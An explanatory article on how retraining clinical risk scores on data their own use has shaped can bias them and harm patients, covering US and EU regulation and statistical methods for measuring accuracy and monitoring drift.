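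Researchers can also compare GP practices that switch from one score to another at different times. GP teams in Scotland are moving to version 2.0 of ASSIGN, a cardiovascular score, and the Scottish Government has acknowledged in a letter that it would be preferable for them all to switch at the same time. If they don't, the practices that change late could show what happens under the old score during the same months, as long as their patients are similar to those of the practices that change early. Differences in statin prescribing could appear within a year, but differences in heart attacks and strokes would take much longer.

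## How a biased update can harm patients, and what regulators require

No published study shows that naive retraining has harmed a patient, but a biased score could deprive patients of a treatment that works, either by underestimating their risk or by losing their doctors' trust. Regulators in the United States and Europe have rules on updating medical software, but a manufacturer could follow most of them and still release a biased score.

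### Patients who look safe

Retraining is most likely to harm the kind of patients whom the old score helped most, because the retrained score underestimates their risk the most. New patients of this kind then get a score that is too low and may not receive the treatment that the old score would have prompted.

A reassuring score can be worse than no score. The heart failure patients described earlier have a 45% risk of admission without extra nurse visits and a 25% risk with them. A naively retrained score puts their risk at 30%. If GPs take this to mean that the patients can manage alone, and arrange no visits, the results per 1,000 patients are:

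| | Patients who get visits | Emergency admissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPs have no score | 250 | 400 |
| GPs see the first score | 750 | 300 |
| GPs see the retrained score and arrange no visits | 0 | 450 |

The retrained score leads to 50 more admissions than having no score, because it also causes GPs not to arrange visits they would have arranged on their own judgement.

Patients who are already getting the visits could also be harmed. If the visits have kept someone out of hospital for a year, that person's last emergency admission is further in the past. SPARRA depends heavily on the time since the last admission, so a score of this kind would fall even without retraining, and naive retraining could lower it further. A GP who cancelled the visits because of the low score would be removing the reason for it, just as extra care was the reason the pneumonia patients with asthma looked safe.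 The GP needs to know the patient's risk if the visits stop, which neither the original score nor the retrained one estimates.

When care is scarce, retraining can also send it to the wrong people. Suppose a clinic has 100 places on a support programme and two groups of 100 patients. The programme cuts the first group's risk of admission from 40% to 20%, but the second group's only from 30% to 27%. The original score ranks the first group higher, so that group gets the places, and there are 50 admissions in total. The records now show a risk of 20% in the first group and 30% in the second. After a naive refit, the score ranks the second group higher, so the places go to that group and admissions rise to 67.

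The first group bears nearly all of this harm. The second group gains a little but also takes on any side effects or inconvenience the programme brings. The clinic still fills 100 places at the same cost, so a manager who checked only spending and attendance would see no change.

### Scores that doctors stop using

A hospital may also abandon a score that works. The sepsis model in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* warns of low blood pressure up to six hours ahead, so staff can often prevent it.

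If the model gives 100 patients a risk of 60% and treatment prevents half of the expected episodes, 30 patients will have an episode. An evaluator who compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model's estimates are twice the true risk. If the hospital then switches the model off and staff stop treating early, 60 of the next 100 such patients will have an episode. Retraining could cause the same harm, because the new estimate would be 30%, and staff who act only on risks above 50% would not treat these patients early.

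The article suggests measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations. If they usually follow them, apparent inaccuracy may be a sign of success and a reason to use the model more widely. Adherence is useful to know, but it cannot establish that the model succeeded, because the records would contain the same 30 episodes if staff had consistently given an ineffective treatment to patients whose risk was only 30% to begin with.

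Doctors may also lose trust in a score if it swings between versions, as it did for drug D, while the disease stays the same. Doctors who stop trusting a score will ignore its correct estimates as well as its wrong ones. The patients harmed most would be those whose risk only the score would have revealed, such as the people GPs hoped to find by reviewing SPARRA scores between 40 and 60.

Lost trust also weakens the feedback. If doctors ignore a score, it no longer changes outcomes, so the next refit will be more accurate because it will be closer to the risk patients would face without the score.

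### Predictions of death that come true

In the examples so far, a high predicted risk has led to more treatment, but sometimes it leads to less. The same article describes a hypothetical model that helps doctors decide who should receive venovenous ECMO, a form of life support in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and has serious complications, so the hospital in this example does not offer it to patients with less than a 10% chance of survival.

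Analysts train the model on records from 2015 to 2020. For a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, it predicts a 9% chance of survival. Because of this prediction, doctors refuse ECMO to such patients from 2020 to 2025, and the patients die. When the analysts retrain the model on records from those years, the predicted chance of survival falls to 0%, and doctors continue to refuse ECMO.

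The 9% is a poor basis for the decision even before retraining. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12% of these patients survive with ECMO and 3% without it, and that two-thirds received it before 2020. Overall survival is then 9%, which is below the cutoff, although survival with ECMO is above it. Once doctors refuse ECMO to everyone in the group, survival drops to 3%, which means six fewer survivors per 100 patients.

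| | Sepsis model | ECMO model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a high predicted risk | More treatment | Less treatment |
| Apparent accuracy while in use | Falls | Holds up or improves |
| Error after retraining | Makes patients look too safe | Makes patients look beyond help |
| Who is harmed | Later sepsis patients, if staff stop treating early | Transplant patients refused ECMO |

The sepsis loop is also easier to reverse than the ECMO loop. If staff stop treating sepsis patients early, the episodes return, and the next refit raises the estimated risk again. With ECMO, no transplant patient receives the treatment, so the hospital's records can never show that it would have helped. Even if ECMO improved until 20% of these patients could survive with it, the retrained model would still predict 0% survival.

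Refusing ECMO is sometimes right, because the treatment may well be futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who can't have a heart transplant, and the machine may save someone else. But clinicians can't tell from a high risk of death whether treatment would help.

Doctors already use some scores to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from aggressive treatment that doctors expect to be futile. The researchers also warn that an accurate model will predict worse outcomes for groups that have had poor care in the past. If doctors respond by withholding an effective treatment from these groups, using the model will prolong their disadvantage.

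### When discrimination improves and patients do worse

Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a model can harm patients without losing its ability to rank them. In their main example, a hospital gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to reduce overtreatment. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefit.

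Invented survival rates for two groups of equal size show the effect on the AUROC:

| | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it | 60% | 25% | 0.68 |

Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 15 more in every 100 die within six months. This widens the gap between the two groups' outcomes, which makes survivors easier to tell from non-survivors and so raises the AUROC.

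A model that helps patients can lower its own AUROC. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 10% of a low-risk group and 30% of an equally large high-risk group have a heart attack. Doctors then use a model to give the drug to the high-risk group, and that group's rate falls to 20%. The model's AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together.

Whether a change in the AUROC is good or bad news therefore depends on what the model predicts and how doctors treated patients before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list the possibilities:

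| Predicted outcome, and who gets treatment | Treatment before the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival; patients likely to have it | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Good; patients likely to have it | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack; patients likely to have it | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad; patients likely to have it | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |

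These results hold in a deliberately simple setting, where the treatment, the outcome and the single covariate each have two possible values. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or nobody. Afterwards, they follow a cutoff that separates the two groups defined by the covariate, and the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUROC must come from that group. With many covariates, or doctors who sometimes overrule the model, the table may give the wrong answer. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only to judge, after the fact, whether a model that a hospital introduced without a proper trial did harm.

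Within that setting, the researchers varied the size of the treatment effect within reasonable ranges and kept only treatments that help on average. They still found harmful models whose AUROC rose, sometimes by more than 0.1. They also suggest that successful treatment could partly explain a model's poor accuracy after its introduction, such as the poor accuracy an earlier study reported for a widely used US sepsis model. It could equally be that the model predicted poorly from the start.

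They also show that a model that changes who gets treatment can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care has changed. If a hospital insists on stable calibration, only a model that does not affect outcomes can meet that requirement.

The study covers the introduction of one model and involves no retraining, but it still applies to one kind of naive update. Suppose an old score led doctors to treat every patient in a clinic, and a score refitted to those records leads them to treat only the half who look worse. The third row of the table then applies. If the treatment worked, the other half will do worse without it and the AUROC will fall, so in this case the harm would be visible. Most old scores, however, have led doctors to treat some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that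 starting point to future work.

### US rules for planned updates

Regulators have traditionally approved medical devices as fixed products, but a score that analysts keep retraining changes after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles this through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell the device. If FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact.

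The idea goes back to a discussion paper the FDA published in 2019. Liley and colleagues called that proposal "potentially seriously flawed" because it allowed manufacturers to update a model as long as they monitored its performance. Once a model has changed patients' outcomes, its performance measured against those outcomes is a poor guide to whether an update is safe.

Later guidance is much more detailed. The previous version (2024) of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* recommends keeping test data separate from training data and comparing each modified device with both the original and the most recent version of the device. Manufacturers should not release an update that fails its tests unless they can resolve the failure.

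A naively retrained score could pass all of these tests. On recent records for drug D, for example, the biased score of 24% would match the admission rate and so appear more accurate than the original 40%. Keeping the test records separate from the training records does not help, because doctors had seen the original score for those patients too.

Test records from before anyone used the score would favour the original. But the 2024 guidance also recommends explaining how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that performance reflects current patients and the current standard of care. This is good advice for drift, which the guidance gives as an example of a trigger for retraining, but it makes the bias harder to see when the score has changed care.

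An FDA example shows how this could happen. A hypothetical intensive care monitor sounds an alarm when a patient starts to become unstable, and the manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without losing much sensitivity. If staff respond quickly and the patient recovers, someone reviewing the record later might count the alarm as false. If 60 of 100 alarms are justified, but prompt treatment prevents visible deterioration in 30 of those 60 patients, the records will seem to contain 70 false alarms instead of 40. The retrained model could then fail to sound an alarm for patients like those 30.

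Whether successful treatment made a true alarm count as false would depend on how the manufacturer defined a true alarm. It would not if clinicians judged the signals recorded at the moment of the alarm, without knowing what happened next. FDA recommends that manufacturers justify this reference standard, the method they use to decide what was really wrong with each patient.

An appendix to the 2024 guidance lists questions for manufacturers to consider, and a few come close to addressing this problem. One is whether retraining could introduce bias and how the manufacturer would reduce it. Another is whether errors in the reference standard are correlated with the device's own errors. Prevented events fit that description well, because they are missing mainly among the patients the device flagged. A manufacturer that understood the feedback could explain it in reply to either question. But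 none of the questions is directly about whether doctors' responses to the device have changed the outcomes in the new data, so a manufacturer could reply only about underrepresented groups or mistaken diagnoses.

Other questions about what happens after an update cover tracking adverse events for each version, detecting changes in performance among subgroups of patients, and having criteria for returning to an earlier version. In the case of drug D, returning to the original score would be an effective remedy if someone noticed the extra admissions and connected them with the update. The manufacturer is also asked to consider rerunning earlier patients' data through the new model and telling users about any important differences. Rerunning the data would reveal a sudden drop in the scores of patients who had been getting treatment.

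Van Amsterdam and colleagues objected that the monitoring planned in earlier FDA principles seemed to concentrate on predictive performance. The 2024 guidance adds adverse events but still gives performance as its example of effectiveness. Liley and colleagues' criticism therefore remains largely valid. The guidance now gives FDA reviewers an opportunity to ask about feedback, but it is not binding and contains no instruction to do so.

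Only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized between 2023 and 2025 had an authorized plan of this kind, according to a study reported by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Without one, a manufacturer may need to submit a new application for a significant change. The application gives FDA another chance to examine the update, but the review would not reveal the bias if the evidence came from the same kind of records. FDA's rules also cover only software that legally counts as a medical device, which leaves out some risk scores.

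### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws to mention feedback loops. Article 15, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service. Developers must remove or minimize the risk that a system's biased outputs will enter the data it uses later, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

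This describes the ECMO model well if the model keeps learning from its own patients, but it fits naive retraining less well. The first score for drug D was correct, doctors acted on it, and the bias appeared only in its replacement. A score that analysts refit once a year and release as a new version may also not count as a system that "continues to learn". A court or regulator could read the article broadly enough to cover both cases, but a manufacturer could dispute that reading.

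Another sentence in Article 15 may be more useful because it applies to all high-risk systems. It requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people, such as doctors responding to a score. But the wording is so general that a developer who had never heard of the problem would be unlikely to learn about it from this sentence.

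The European Union's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in medical devices and other products covered by the laws in Annex I. AI in one of these products is high-risk if the product needs an independent conformity assessment before sale, according to *CHAPTER III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant articles.

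If a score is on the market before the Act's start date, the Act will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Refitting the coefficients while keeping the same covariates and type of model might not count as a significant change, in which case a manufacturer could keep retraining an old score without meeting Article 15's requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

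Article 15 may never apply to most medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a different part of Annex I as part of a reform of device law. The high-risk requirements, including Article 15, would then apply to devices only if the Commission specifically extended them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the proposal. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's late-November report *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

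Supporters of exemptions from the AI Act want to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organizations, warns that exemptions and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Losing Article 15 of the Act would modestly weaken safeguards against naive retraining, because it is the only provision that would require developers to consider feedback.

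### Device law in the EU and the UK

Until the AI Act's rules apply, the EU's Medical Devices Regulation governs changes to a score that counts as a medical device. If a device's technical documentation needs approval, its manufacturer must go back to its notified body, an independent organization that assesses devices, before making a change that could affect safety or performance. Liley and colleagues wrote in 2021 that EU countries had procedures only for static scores and treated an updated score as a new tool.

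They saw an advantage in this because a new tool needs a new evaluation, which will expose the bias if it uses patients for whom nobody calculated the old score. They also noted that repeated evaluations are costly and that withholding a score raises ethical problems. But the advantage depends on which patients the manufacturer chooses. An evaluation on ordinary recent records would favour the biased score, as it would in the United States.

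The proposed reform would make updates easier. RAPS reports that the Commission wants to allow change control plans like FDA's, so that notified bodies could accept planned changes to software, including AI. Unless the final rules specify how to handle outcomes that the old score has influenced, the EU system would have the same weakness as the US one.

Great Britain is outside the AI Act and has its own device regulations. In 2023, the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published principles for change control plans with FDA and Health Canada. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticized these principles, among others, for relying on predictive performance. Since June 2025, British law has required manufacturers to monitor their devices more actively after sale and report serious incidents. But an admission after a falsely low score would rarely look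 like an incident, because the score would have appeared to work normally.

Researchers also often call for more monitoring. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends continuous auditing, surveillance and requirements for periodic recalibration. It also points out that TRIPOD+AI, the main reporting guideline for prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatment prompted by a model might affect its performance. Adding that requirement to the guideline would help. But requiring recalibration without also requiring an adjustment for treatment could do harm, because it would oblige manufacturers to carry out the update that causes the bias.

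Regulation may also discourage one of the remedies. Liley and colleagues suggest that a health service could specify exactly how doctors should respond to a score, which would make the score's effect easier to model. They warn, citing the MHRA, that this might bring the whole procedure under medical device regulation. A health service that lets each doctor decide how to respond may face fewer rules, but it will know less about how the score changed care when it replaces the score.

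## Measuring accuracy when the score changes the outcome

Before retraining a score, a health service has to work out whether it has become less accurate or only looks that way. Suppose a score flags 200 of every 1,000 patients. In records from before its introduction, 40% of the patients it would have flagged had the event. A year after doctors start using it, the figure is 24%. If the patients have become healthier, this is drift, and retraining will help. If doctors have prevented 32 of the 80 expected events, the score is as accurate as before, and naive retraining will weaken the warning that prompted them to act. The fall could also have both causes.

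*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) uses the term "performative drift" for change caused by a model's own predictions. Checking whether the patients have changed won't distinguish it from ordinary drift. In the readmission example from *When Predictions Shape Reality*, the patients who arrive may look the same as before, but fewer of them are readmitted.

Event rates alone are no better a guide. A rate can fall because of drift, and Ansari, Baur and Admon point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that a rate that stays level does not prove the score has failed. The score may still be accurate while doctors do not trust it or have no effective treatment to offer.

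### Choosing which patients to count

Treatment changes some patients' outcomes, so comparing predictions with outcomes in all patients can misstate a score's accuracy. Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, measured this error in simulated groups of 1,000 patients. They built a score to predict risk without treatment, then gave about half of the patients a treatment that halved the odds of the event. Because the patients were simulated, they knew what would have happened if nobody had been treated. The table shows the average AUROC over 10,000 repetitions.

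| How doctors chose whom to treat | True AUROC | All patients | Untreated patients only | Untreated patients, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| More often at higher risk | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nearly everyone above an 18% risk | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Partly on a strong risk factor missing from the records | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

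Counting all patients also made the score look badly calibrated. In these four cases, the number of events was only 72% to 79% of what the score predicted, even though its predictions of untreated risk were right on average. Random treatment barely affected the ranking but still made the score appear to overpredict.

Leaving out the treated patients solves the problem if doctors treat at random, which they rarely do. If they treat the patients at highest risk, the remaining patients are mostly at low risk and harder to rank. With the 18% cutoff, the average prediction for untreated patients was almost exactly right, but this was little evidence of good calibration above the cutoff, because so few of those patients were left.

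The result in the last row is worse. Doctors had treated many of the patients with the unrecorded risk factor, so the untreated patients were at lower risk than their records suggested and had only 39% of the predicted events. An analyst who counted only untreated patients would have concluded that the score predicted more than twice as many events as it should. Counting all patients gave 76%, which was closer to the truth.

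Reweighting is meant to correct for this selection. Analysts estimate each patient's chance of treatment from the records, then weight the untreated patients to also represent similar patients who were treated. If doctors treat 80% of patients of a certain kind, each untreated one counts as five patients. If they treat 20%, each counts as 1.25. This works when the records contain all the important reasons for treatment. It failed in the last row because some of those reasons were missing from the records.

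Reweighting also needs some untreated patients of every kind. If doctors treat everyone above a cutoff, there are no untreated patients above it to reweight. The simulated doctors left a few such patients untreated, but their weights were so large that the AUROC varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.04 without weights.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues advise against recalibrating the score before testing it, because this would hide real errors along with the effect of treatment. They also advise against adding treatment as a covariate, because analysts would then be testing a different score from the one in use.

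Treatment often starts some time after the prediction. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, handle this by following each patient only while the patient keeps to the treatment plan being assessed. In a test of predicted survival without a liver transplant, for example, a patient who receives a transplant after three months contributes only those three months. Analysts then give more weight to similar patients who are still waiting. The method has the same two weaknesses as ordinary reweighting, but it allows for changes in a patient's condition that lead to treatment. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted risk under particular treatments, none of which had assessed how accurate the predictions were.

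*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) describes methods for estimating how a score would perform under a different pattern of treatment. These methods can be used even if the score was poorly specified, so a hospital could apply them to an old score without rebuilding it.

Pausing the treatment programme would give outcomes unaffected by it for everyone, but patients would lose care that may be helping them. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) also notes that a hospital might have to furlough the programme's staff or find them other work. Randomly withholding the score for some patients is a less drastic way to get comparable outcomes.

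### Using both groups in a randomized trial

Chen and colleagues consider hospitals that have already run a randomized trial of the treatment. The control group, whose patients were randomly assigned to go untreated, gives an unbiased estimate of how well a score predicts risk without the treatment. But using only the control group wastes the data from everyone else.

The tempting shortcut is to calculate the AUROC separately in each group and average the two, weighted by the share of patients in each. Chen and colleagues derive the error this causes:

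true AUROC − averaged AUROC = αδ − βσ

Here δ is the amount by which the true AUROC exceeds 0.5, and σ is the covariance between a patient's rank on the score and the change in that patient's risk from treatment. The multipliers depend on the trial:

- α = πτ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁) / (μ₁(1 − μ₁))
- β = π / (μ₁(1 − μ₁))

The share of patients treated is π, the event rates without and with treatment are μ₀ and μ₁, and τ is μ₁ − μ₀.

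In the earlier heart attack example, giving a drug to the high-risk group lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.60. Suppose a trial gives the drug to half of each group, and the drug does nothing for the low-risk patients. The averaged AUROC is then 0.63, which is 0.03 too low. The formula gives the same answer, with αδ about −0.02 and βσ about −0.05. Most of the error comes from σ, because the drug helps the patients the score ranks highest.

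This error can make a hospital choose the wrong score. In the earlier example, the support programme cuts one group's risk from 40% to 20% and another's from 30% to 27%. A score that ranks the first group higher has a true AUROC of 0.55, and one that ranks the second group higher has 0.45. If 58% of patients in a trial join the programme, their averaged AUROCs are 0.49 and 0.51, so a hospital comparing these averages would choose the worse score. In general, the score with the higher averaged AUROC is the wrong choice when its lead is smaller than β times the difference between the two scores' values of σ.

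Chen and colleagues' alternative, nuisance parameter weighting, estimates what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. It does this in two ways and averages the results:

- Analysts use the control group to estimate each treated patient's untreated risk. A patient with a 30% risk then counts as 0.3 of a patient with the event and 0.7 of a patient without it.
- Analysts start from the patient's actual outcome and add back the estimated effect of treatment. If treatment lowered the risk by 10 points, a patient who stayed well counts as 0.1 of a patient with the event and 0.9 of a patient without it.

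The method then combines this with the estimate from the control group. In tests on 200 simulated patients, it had smaller errors than using the control group alone, and its advantage grew as the estimates of risks and effects improved. When those estimates were poor, it still outperformed the control group alone for most models, but it outperformed simple averaging only for models with a true AUROC of at least 0.7.

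A second test used 15,806 records of urinary infections. Laboratories had tested each infection for resistance to several antibiotics, so the researchers knew the outcome under both drugs they compared. They randomly hid one result per patient to imitate a trial. In samples of up to 1,000, the new method ranked 31 models more accurately than using the control group alone did, while simple averaging ranked them less accurately.

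The third test used a real trial at Michigan Medicine, in which 1,518 discharged patients were randomly assigned to get check-in phone calls or not. The hospital wanted to know whether a newer model from the software company Epic predicted readmission better than the LACE index it already used. Analysts using only the control group needed a trial of over 1,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement, compared with 200 using the new method.

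Extra data alone can't explain that fivefold saving. The trial of 1,000 patients had 423 in its control group, so even if every treated patient were as informative as a control patient, analysts would still need about 423 patients in total. The rest of the saving must come from the estimated risks and effects. If those estimates are wrong, the hospital could become confident too soon. No one knows the two models' true accuracy in this trial. Chen and colleagues advise checking the quality of the estimates first.

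### Adding back the events that a score prevented

Most hospitals have no such trial. Ansari and colleagues correct the ordinary accuracy measures using records from routine care and an estimate of how many events the score has prevented. They aim to recover how accurately the score predicts the risk patients would face if they received usual treatment and the score were not in use. Chen and colleagues instead measure accuracy against the risk without any of the treatment being studied.

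Let A mean that the score flags a patient and D that the patient has the event. CE is the causal effect of the score on the overall event rate, so it is negative when the score prevents events. The derivation has three steps:

1. Without the score, the overall event rate would be P(D) − CE.
2. If doctors respond only to flags, unflagged patients have the same event rate with or without the score, P(D | not A).
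3. All the prevented events must therefore have been among flagged patients, so adding them back gives the flagged patients' event rate without the score.

This leads to four formulas:

- Positive predictive value = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)
- Sensitivity = 1 − P(D | not A) P(not A) / (P(D) − CE)
- Specificity = P(not A) (1 − P(D | not A)) / (1 − P(D) + CE)
- Negative predictive value = 1 − P(D | not A)

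The last of these is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event, and it needs no correction.

In the example at the start of this section, the score flags 20% of patients, and events follow in 24% of flagged patients and 5% of unflagged ones. Suppose the score has lowered the overall event rate by 3.2 percentage points. For every 1,000 patients:

| | As recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
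| Events among 200 flagged patients | 48 | 80 |
| Events among 800 unflagged patients | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 40% |
| Sensitivity | 55% | 67% |
| Specificity | 83% | 86% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

The corrected positive predictive value is the same as before the score came into use, so there has been no drift among flagged patients and no reason to retrain. If the score had lowered the event rate by only 1.6 points, the corrected value would be 32%. Drift would then explain 8 points of the fall from 40% to 24%, and prevented events would explain the other 8. The score would need updating, but a naive refit would still overcorrect because it would be calibrated to 24% instead of 32%.

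Everything depends on the 3.2 points, which nobody can observe directly. Ansari and colleagues calculate them from the treatment. Patients who would be treated either way, or neither way, contribute nothing, because the score does not change their care. The effect of the score is therefore

CE = (effect of treatment × share treated now) − (effect of treatment × share treated before the score)

where each effect is the average among the patients treated at that time. If treatment lowers risk by 20 points, and doctors gave it to 4% of patients before the score and 20% afterwards, CE is −4.0 + 0.8, or −3.2 points.

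Analysts need a good estimate of the treatment effect, but doctors' reasons for treating patients can distort that estimate. If analysts put the effect at 15 points when it is really 20, CE becomes −2.4 and the corrected positive predictive value is 36%, so they would see 4 points of drift that had not happened. The error is smaller when the score has led to few extra treatments per flagged patient.

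For this reason, Ansari and colleagues expect little error where capacity is fixed, as in a full intensive care unit. A score there can change who gets a bed but not how many people do. But if beds go to flagged patients instead of unflagged ones, the unflagged patients may have more events than they would have had without the score, which would break the assumption in the second step.

The same assumption makes it harder to correct the AUROC, which requires repeating the calculation at every possible cutoff. At cutoffs above the one doctors use, the "unflagged" group includes patients whom the score did flag and doctors treated.

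The distortion can be large. In Ansari and colleagues' simulation of an unchanged model, the true AUROC was 0.86, but the measured AUROC was 0.24 in the most extreme case. That is far below chance, because successful treatment had left flagged patients with fewer events than unflagged ones.

They then tested the correction in a simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, the relative error was about 40% for measured sensitivity and about 65% for measured positive predictive value. A relative error of 65% would make a true value of 40% look like 14%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones, including when another new test or score also increased treatment.

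These results are encouraging for the formulas, but the simulated clinicians did not use information that the score lacked. Real doctors often use such information, which makes the treatment effect much harder to estimate. When something else has also increased treatment, the method uses the event rate of unflagged patients from before the score was introduced, so it could miss drift in that group. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and one prediction per patient.

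### Charts that watch for drift

*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) adapted a chart from industrial quality control to catch a failing score sooner than periodic checks would. Analysts update this CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart after every patient, keeping a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions. If patients with a score of 20% really have a 30% risk, the total rises by about 10 events per 100 patients. The chart raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, which the analysts set to keep false alarms rare over the whole monitoring period.

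The chart uses only patients who received standard care. Feng and colleagues avoid reweighting because doctors' trust in a score can change with experience, which changes each patient's chance of treatment. For example, how likely clinicians were to respond to alerts from TREWS, a sepsis warning system, depended on their earlier experience with it.

Leaving out treated patients usually causes selection bias, but Feng and colleagues prove that the chart can work under either of two conditions. The first is that doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to patients' untreated risk, among patients with the same score and other recorded characteristics. The second is that the selection bias stays constant. Suppose doctors always treat the frailest patients, so that untreated patients with a score of 20% have an event rate of 15% every year. That rate underestimates the whole group's untreated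 risk, but if the bias is constant, a rise from 15% to 20% means that the whole group's risk has also risen by 5 points.

A comparison of this kind could reveal the bias in a naive refit before its release. In the drug D example, 200 patients stayed on the drug and 80 of them were admitted. The retrained score of 24% would have predicted only 48 admissions. This check works only if the 200 were typical of everyone on D.

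The chart works least well when doctors follow the score most closely. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, and risk changed most among the patients at highest risk. Few of these patients went untreated, so the alarm came much later than when doctors ignored the score. Ansari and colleagues object that ordinary accuracy measures are also most distorted when doctors follow the score closely, so hospitals would most need the chart when it is least effective. The simulated chart also missed more changes if doctors altered their treatment habits just as the score began to fail.

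Retraining delayed alarms too, by a median of 80 patients after a large change in risk. After a small change, fewer than half of the simulations produced an alarm, because the model often adapted first. This adaptation is good here because the model learned from patients on standard care. Feng and colleagues advise using different patients for retraining and monitoring.

The researchers also tried the chart on stored records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after an operation. When the model was left unchanged, the chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun that May. The pandemic had altered who had surgery, and the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A model retrained after every ten patients triggered no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so the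 comparison is weak evidence that retraining solved the problem. Because the test used old records, the model also had not influenced anyone's care.

### What a chart should measure

A later paper, *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), compares several quantities a chart could track. Its example is a model that predicts readmission within 30 days and leads doctors to book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. The researchers want to know how accurate the model would be if every patient had an appointment, and how accurate it would be if none did.

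Ordinary records make the positive predictive value look too low and the negative predictive value look too high. Ansari and colleagues' correction leaves the negative predictive value unchanged, but the two results concern different risks. With or without a score, doctors may book appointments for some unflagged patients who worry them. The unflagged patients left without an appointment would then be at lower risk than unflagged patients in general. That difference matters when predicting risk without an appointment, but not when predicting risk under usual care.

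The researchers simulated a sudden rise in readmission risk and compared an unadjusted chart with charts that tracked:

- the average positive and negative predictive values
- the same values within chosen groups of patients
- whether predictions were too extreme, meaning further towards 0% or 100% than the true risk, in any of those groups

The unadjusted chart signaled fastest when risk rose in all patients, but only because the model's success had already lowered the measured positive predictive value. In other cases, it was among the slowest.

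Of the adjusted charts, the one for extreme predictions was consistently the best at detecting the change. It doesn't need reweighting, so it avoids dividing by a very small chance of treatment, a problem that becomes more likely as a score gets more accurate. It also doesn't need a preliminary study of how doctors choose treatments. But it requires records of everything that affects both treatment and risk, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated for a small group from the start.

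Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when the change affected patients with appointments, but slowed it when the change affected patients without them. Doctors booked appointments less often than random assignment did, so randomization provided more patients with appointments.

These charts can show a hospital that something has changed, but not how accurate the score now is. The hospital should therefore investigate an alarm before retraining the score. Ansari and colleagues' formulas could help with that investigation if the hospital has a credible estimate of the treatment effect.

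### Estimating the treatment effect while the score changes

Reweighting doesn't work when a strict cutoff determines who is treated, but a regression discontinuity design can be used. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues extended this design to scores and cutoffs that change. Their method estimates the effect of treatment, not the accuracy of the score.

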